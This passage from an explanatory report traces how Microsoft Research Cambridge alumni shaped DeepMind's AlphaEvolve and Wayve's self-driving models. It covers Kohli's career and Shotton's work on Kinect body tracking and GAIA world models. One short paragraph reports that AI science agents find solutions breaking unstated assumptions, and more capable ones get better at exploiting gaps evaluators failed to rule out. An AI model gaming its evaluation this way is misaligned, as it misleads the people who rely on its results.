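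In nearly all of these successes, someone already had a working system and a reliable way to score changes to it. Kohli described such a scoring method as the main requirement for using AlphaEvolve.

### How much AlphaEvolve owes to DeepCoder

DeepCoder and AlphaEvolve both use a learned model to guide their search through a huge space of programs. They check every candidate by running it, and they produce code that people can read.

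DeepCoder and AlphaEvolve use the model very differently, though. DeepCoder's network made one set of predictions and left the rest to conventional search, which made no use of the results from failed candidates. AlphaEvolve's language model writes the code and is given the scores of earlier attempts. This is much closer to the approach that did so badly in 2016, although Balog and colleagues had acknowledged that a more sophisticated network might make it work. When Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to a single small language model, its results on matrix multiplication got worse. Better language models, which did not come from the Cambridge lab, were therefore a large part of what changed.

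The shared plan predates DeepCoder. Balog and colleagues credited a 2013 system by Menon and others with the idea of using clues in the examples to guide a search. That system learned from only 280 problems, however, and relied on clues written by hand. Outside program synthesis, AlphaGo had used a network to narrow its search before DeepCoder. Novikov and colleagues place AlphaEvolve in a long tradition of evolving programs by random changes and selection, and in work since the 1980s on automatically speeding up code. Their account of that history mentions FunSearch, AlphaTensor and the competition-programming system AlphaCode, but not DeepCoder.

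Kohli's account also begins with DeepMind's game-playing systems, and his 2026 essay on AI and science, *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, covers AlphaEvolve without mentioning DeepCoder. This is only weak evidence against a link to DeepCoder, since a senior manager has reason to credit his own company's earlier successes. But it leaves the case for a link resting mostly on who worked on both projects.

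At least three of AlphaEvolve's 18 authors had worked at Microsoft: Balog, Nowozin and Kohli. Balog's role looks the most important, because he is one of nine authors credited with equal contributions. But he wrote DeepCoder as an intern, while affiliated with the University of Cambridge and a Max Planck institute in Germany, so Microsoft cannot take much credit for his training. Gaunt, Brockschmidt and Tarlow are not among the 18.

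AlphaEvolve's authors also had experience of program synthesis from outside the Cambridge lab. Another of the 18, Swarat Chaudhuri, co-wrote λ², one of the tools that DeepCoder's network made faster. In 2018 he and Kohli published a method that first trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a readable program that behaved like the network. The stated benefits were that people could interpret the program and verify its behaviour, and Kohli later cited much the same benefits for FunSearch.

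Most plausibly, DeepMind gained people who already believed in combining neural networks with program search, and who knew from experience how badly a network could perform without a search to correct it. That background would have helped anyone designing AlphaEvolve. This is a much weaker claim than saying that DeepCoder's method was brought to DeepMind and developed into AlphaEvolve.

### Kohli's route to DeepMind

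Kohli studied at NIT Warangal in India, took a PhD at Oxford Brookes University and did postdoctoral research at Cambridge, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pushmeet Kohli* profile. His thesis was on energy functions and graph cuts, mathematical tools common in computer vision. He then spent about ten years at Microsoft (eleven, according to Analytics India Magazine). He worked in the company's labs in Seattle, Cambridge and Bangalore and was technical adviser to Rick Rashid, its chief research officer, according to Caltech's *Pushmeet Kohli* profile.

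In Cambridge he belonged to the Machine Learning and Perception group, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Pushmeet Kohli* page. His last Microsoft job, and the one Google mentions in its short biographies of him, was director of research for the Cognition group. It is unclear how he divided the ten years among the three places, and some of what he brought to DeepMind may have come more from Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle than from Cambridge.

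TerpreT is probably the best evidence of a Cambridge influence. Like the lab's Infer.NET, it was a probabilistic programming language, a tool for writing statistical models as code. Kohli still listed probabilistic programming among his interests after he moved to DeepMind.

Kohli mostly credits DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis for his change of direction. In his essay, Kohli describes his earlier research as teaching computers to see and building systems that keep software reliable. He enjoyed the puzzles but wanted to understand nature. A chance meeting with Hassabis persuaded him to join DeepMind, and Hassabis later encouraged him to set up its AI for Science programme, whose best-known result is AlphaFold. Kohli thought predicting protein structures suited AI because it had a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and decades of experimental data. Program search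 shares the first two features, but nothing in his Microsoft work suggests he would move into biology.

### Reliability and watermarking

Kohli's interest in reliability carried over more clearly to DeepMind. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East credits him with establishing the company's Safe and Reliable AI team, and he was later head of research for AI for science, robustness and reliability. His stated interests there included ways to interpret and verify what a neural network has learned.

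He co-wrote a 2023 *Nature Medicine* paper on when to trust a medical AI (abstract on Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* page). Rather than trying to make the AI itself more accurate, the researchers trained a second system to decide, for each scan, whether to accept the AI's answer or pass the scan to a doctor. Training it required only a set of scans with the AI's predictions, the doctors' diagnoses and the correct answers, so a hospital could use it without access to the AI's original training data.

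They tested it on data from a large British breast-screening programme, where two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. The combined system produced 25% fewer false alarms than this arrangement while finding as many cancers, and it reduced the need for doctors to read scans by 66%. The AI alone did much worse on patients from a new population, but 40 cases were enough to retune the combined system so that it beat both the AI and the doctors. Yoram Bachrach, another former member of the Cambridge lab, was a co-author.

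Checking answers is harder when nobody has said exactly what counts as a good one. DeepCoder accepted any program that fitted all five examples, even if the user had meant something else. Kohli reports the same difficulty with AI agents that do science, which tend to find solutions that break assumptions the scientists never wrote down. Graepel and Herbrich had worried about something similar when they refused to reward Xbox players for captured flags. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they get better at finding solutions the evaluator failed to rule out.

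Google Research also credits Kohli's team with SynthID, which watermarks AI-generated content with a signal that software can detect but people do not notice. The watermark can show that a picture came from a particular company's AI, but a picture without one could still be AI-generated, since other AI systems may not add watermarks.

In 2026 Kohli is a vice president at Google DeepMind, where he leads the AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit, and chief scientist of Google Cloud, as Google's *Pushmeet Kohli* author page confirms. The unit covers biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Hassabis, who recruited him, gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge, with responsibility for developing the Gemini models and for frontier AI research (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026).

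Kohli's unit, by contrast, mostly applies frontier models to other problems, though the two kinds of work overlap. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which shortened the overall training time by 1%.

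## Jamie Shotton and the path from body tracking to self-driving at Wayve

Jamie Shotton probably got more of his training at the Cambridge lab than Graepel or Kohli did, because he first came as an intern and had a supervisor there during his PhD. His best-known work for Microsoft was Kinect's body tracking, and he has been chief scientist at Wayve since 2021. He and Wayve's co-founder Alex Kendall had the same supervisor at the University of Cambridge, so the university may have played as large a part in his move to Wayve as the lab did.

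Shotton was finishing a computer science degree when friends suggested he ask Andrew Blake, later the lab's director, about an internship. He then took a PhD largely because he wanted to work at the lab full time, according to Linn in *Microsoft researcher Jamie Shotton receives MIT Tech Review young innovator honor*. Blake supervised him jointly with Roberto Cipolla, a professor at the university. On his website, Shotton gives the PhD's date as 2007 and its department as the university's engineering department.

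Shotton was a postdoc at the lab in 2008 and a principal researcher by 2015, and later headed Microsoft's Mixed Reality and AI Labs in Cambridge, Zurich and Belgrade. When Wayve announced his appointment in September 2021, it said he had led those labs for 13 years, but that is probably his total time at Microsoft, since he was still a postdoc in 2008. He now leads Wayve Labs, the company's research arm, according to *Jamie Shotton* (2026), the profile for his keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference.

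### How Kinect finds a body

In 2008 colleagues from Microsoft's headquarters asked the lab to help with a games system that could follow a player's movements in real time. Shotton suggested teaching it to recognise parts of the body. Blake told him this "would never work", but about a month later Shotton showed him a prototype.

Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, in *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images* (2011), describe the method. Kinect's camera produces a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. The program first decides which of 31 body parts each pixel belongs to, using very simple comparisons. For a pixel $x$ at depth $d(x)$, it looks up the depth at two nearby points and subtracts one from the other:

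$$f(x) = d\left(x + \frac{u}{d(x)}\right) - d\left(x + \frac{v}{d(x)}\right)$$

The offsets $u$ and $v$ set where to look, and dividing them by the depth makes the comparison work at any distance. When a player steps back from two metres to four, they look half as big and an offset of 64 pixels shrinks to 32, so it still reaches the same part of the body.

Suppose $u$ points upwards and $v$ is zero. For a pixel at the top of the head, the upper point falls on the background, which the program treats as very far away, so $f$ is large. For a pixel on the chest, the upper point is still on the body at about the same depth, so $f$ is close to zero. One comparison gives little information, but a decision tree makes up to 20 in sequence, and each result determines the next comparison. The end of each branch stores a probability for every body part, and the program averages these probabilities over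 three trees.

The comparisons come from training. At each branching point, the training program tries 2,000 random pairs of offsets with 50 thresholds each and keeps the one with the largest gain in information:

$$G = H(Q) - \frac{|Q_l|}{|Q|}H(Q_l) - \frac{|Q_r|}{|Q|}H(Q_r)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of example pixels that reach the branching point, $Q_l$ and $Q_r$ are the groups that go left and right, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how mixed the body parts in a group are. If half the pixels are hands and half are feet, the entropy is one bit. The gain is the full bit if a comparison sends all the hands left and all the feet right, and zero if both groups are still half hands and half feet.

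The last step estimates the positions of the joints from the labelled pixels. For each body part, the program places the pixels in three-dimensional space and finds where they cluster most densely. It gives more weight to pixels whose labels have a high probability and to distant pixels, which each cover more of the body's surface. This point lies on the skin, so the program moves it back by about four centimetres on average to reach the joint.

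All of this uses only the current image. Earlier systems that followed a body from frame to frame were often fast, but struggled to recover once they lost track of it.

### Training on rendered people

The trees needed hundreds of thousands of images with every pixel labelled, far more than people could label by hand, so Shotton and colleagues generated them by computer. They recorded about 500,000 frames of people performing actions such as dancing, kicking and running, discarded near-duplicates, and kept 100,000 poses. Graphics software applied the poses to 15 body models and randomly varied the height, weight, clothing, hairstyle and camera position. Because the software drew each body, it could label every pixel with the correct body part. Depth images suit this approach because they contain no colour or texture to reproduce.

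The images were therefore synthetic but showed real poses. Several times, the researchers trained the system, found poses it handled badly and recorded more of them. Training three trees on a million images took about a day on a cluster of 1,000 processor cores.

They scored the system by average precision, where 1 is a perfect score. A proposed joint counted as correct if it was within 10 centimetres of the true position.

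| Test | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images, player roughly facing the camera | 0.731 |
| Same test, with a faster way of grouping pixels | 0.677 |
| Synthetic images, player facing any direction | 0.655 |
| Real images of 15 people, upper-body joints only | 0.914 |

The system trained on synthetic images but did well on real ones. The real test was easier, though, because it covered fewer joints and probably less varied poses. The faster grouping method reached the paper's headline speed of 200 frames per second on an Xbox 360's graphics chip. The more accurate method ran at about 50 frames per second on a desktop processor.

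Kohli also worked on this research. He co-wrote a longer follow-up paper, *Efficient Human Pose Estimation from Single Depth Images*, with Shotton, Girshick and others, which again relied on a large and varied synthetic training set.

By 2015 Shotton had moved on to Handpose, a project that aimed to track hand movements to the millimetre. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Jamie Shotton FREng*, he then led the team behind hand tracking in HoloLens 2, a headset that overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view. By the time he left Microsoft, he had twice taken computer vision from research to a commercial product.

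### How Wayve's software learns to drive

Kendall and Amar Shah founded Wayve in 2017. Most self-driving systems then relied on thousands of hand-written rules, detailed maps and expensive sensors. Kendall wanted a single neural network to learn the whole task, from raw sensor data to driving decisions. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes an early demonstration in which a car learned to drive in a day from camera footage, with occasional corrections from a safety driver. Trained on less than 40 hours of data from around Cambridge, Wayve's model could soon drive around the block and obey traffic lights. By 2025 the company was training on tens of petabytes of data, some of it from supermarket and parcel delivery vans.

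A network like this can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is harder to check than readable code, so Wayve depends heavily on testing. Testing for accidents on real roads is slow because crashes are rare. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, there is one crash per 535,000 miles driven in the United States, and only 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. That works out to about one collision with a tree every 836 million miles.

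Wayve's answer is GAIA, a series of world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) broke video, text and driving actions into discrete tokens and predicted the next one, much as a language model does with text. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced next-token prediction with a method that starts from random noise.

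GAIA-2 first compresses video by a factor of 384. During training, the researchers mix the compressed video $x$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^\tau = \tau x + (1 - \tau)\epsilon$$

The mixture ranges from pure noise when $\tau$ is 0 to the real video when $\tau$ is 1. The model learns to predict $x - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the video. To create a new scene, it starts with pure noise and takes 50 steps in the direction it predicts, then decompresses the result into matching footage from up to five cameras.

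GAIA-2's training set contained about 25 million two-second video sequences, or roughly 14,000 hours, from Britain, the United States and Germany. A user can specify the car's speed and steering, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. In one example, the researchers gave GAIA-2 a few real frames and set the simulated car to steer into oncoming traffic. In the generated video, the oncoming vehicle swerved to avoid it. GAIA-2 can also redraw a real drive in snow or at night without changing the car's path.

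Russell and colleagues measured how realistic, consistent and controllable the videos were, but those measurements don't establish that a car trained on the videos would drive better. GAIA-2 also learned from ordinary driving, which contains very few crashes, so it may be least reliable in the scenes Wayve most needs to simulate.

Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025 to make this kind of testing more trustworthy. It has 15 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that early studies found GAIA-3's simulated tests closely matched real driving. Wayve is also working with University of Warwick researchers on a government-funded project to validate such models.

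Wayve's LINGO models can comment as the car drives and answer questions about what it is doing. Wayve eventually wants passengers to be able to request a particular driving style. Explanations would help engineers find mistakes, though a plausible explanation may not match what actually made the car brake.

### Wayve in 2026

Wayve grew from just over 120 people in early 2022 to 600 in 2025. In February 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion, and that its cars had driven in more than 500 cities in a year without first training in them (Wayve, 2026). Wayve Labs has dozens of researchers and engineers and aims to build models for other machines as well as cars, according to Self Driving Cars 360. Shotton reportedly moved in 2024 to lead the company's Vancouver office. In June 2026 Wayve Labs hired Andrea Tagliasacchi, a specialist in 3D vision, in Vancouver.

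In September 2026 Uber began offering rides in Wayve's cars in London. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). A licensed driver still sits behind the wheel. Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxis in May, but Uber's service runs under private hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Later that month Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's software in its cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

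Wayve is a substantial AI company, but driving is a narrower task than those the most capable general models handle. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the British Department for Business and Trade credits Wayve with "frontier capabilities in embodied AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world. The department uses "frontier" more loosely than usual here.

### What Shotton brought with him

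Shotton connects his two jobs through products. In 2015 he told Linn that he was keen to see his projects "out there in the real world", and when he joined Wayve he called self-driving the natural next step in taking AI out of the lab. Kendall also cited Kinect and HoloLens when he welcomed Shotton to Wayve. Of the things Shotton may have brought from Microsoft, experience of turning research into products has the most evidence behind it, though he gained some of that experience while running labs in three cities.

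Synthetic data is a more interesting link between the two jobs, though this is an inference. In both, Shotton worked on systems that needed more examples than anyone could collect, so his colleagues generated them, varying things like the camera's position. Kinect's success with rendered bodies would have given him good reason to take generated driving scenes seriously.

Wayve would probably have built something like GAIA without Shotton, however, since it was interested in simulation before he arrived. Kendall has said that in its first year the company showed a car using skills learned in simulation. The host of Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* credits Kendall with betting on synthetic data and world models from the beginning. Work on LINGO also seems to predate Shotton, since it started a couple of years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Shotton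 co-wrote the first two GAIA papers but is not among the researchers credited with equal contributions to either, so he probably guided the work more than he carried it out.

The methods did not carry over from Kinect to GAIA. Kinect used decision trees to label one image at a time, while GAIA uses large neural networks to generate video. The synthetic data also differs. Kinect's training set was entirely synthetic, produced by hand-programmed graphics software with a correct label for every pixel. GAIA learned from real footage how to generate scenes, and its output supplements a huge amount of real driving data.

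### The university connection

Shotton's work on roads began before Wayve existed. In 2007 Toyota started funding research in Cipolla's group at the University of Cambridge. Researchers there labelled every pixel in a set of driving videos by hand with one of 12 classes, then trained programs to do the labelling. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Alumni stories* lists Shotton's 2008 work as one of these programs. Another was SegNet, a 2015 neural network that Kendall helped to develop during his own PhD under Cipolla. Vijay Badrinarayanan, SegNet's first author, joined Wayve in 2020, the year before Shotton.

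This history explains the move at least as well as Shotton's time at Microsoft does. Kendall seems to have recruited from a research group he knew well, and Shotton had worked on almost exactly the problem the group later gave Kendall. The university may even deserve some credit for Kinect, which labels the pixels of a body much as the earlier programs labelled the pixels of a street. The 2011 paper also cites a 2008 paper by Shotton and Cipolla as an example of decision trees working well.

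The two explanations are hard to separate because Blake, at Microsoft, was Shotton's other supervisor. Linn reports that Blake and Cipolla both urged him to try machine learning when few vision researchers used it. Shotton probably owes his connection to Wayve more to the university, and his qualifications for the chief scientist job more to Microsoft.

Microsoft has also invested in Wayve, in a $1 billion round in May 2024 and again in February 2026. Fortune (2024) called the first round a record for a European AI company. Nvidia, which doesn't share Microsoft's history with Shotton, joined both rounds, so Microsoft's investment is weak evidence that the Cambridge lab contributed to Wayve's research.

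### Two of Shotton's co-authors

Blake, who worked with Shotton on the 2011 Kinect paper, left for the Alan Turing Institute, and Microsoft Research lists him as an emeritus researcher. His clearest connection to Wayve is through Shotton, whom he helped to train and then managed. Andrew Fitzgibbon, the paper's second author, rose to partner researcher at Microsoft and reportedly went on to Graphcore, a British company that designs AI chips, which would have moved him from computer vision to hardware.
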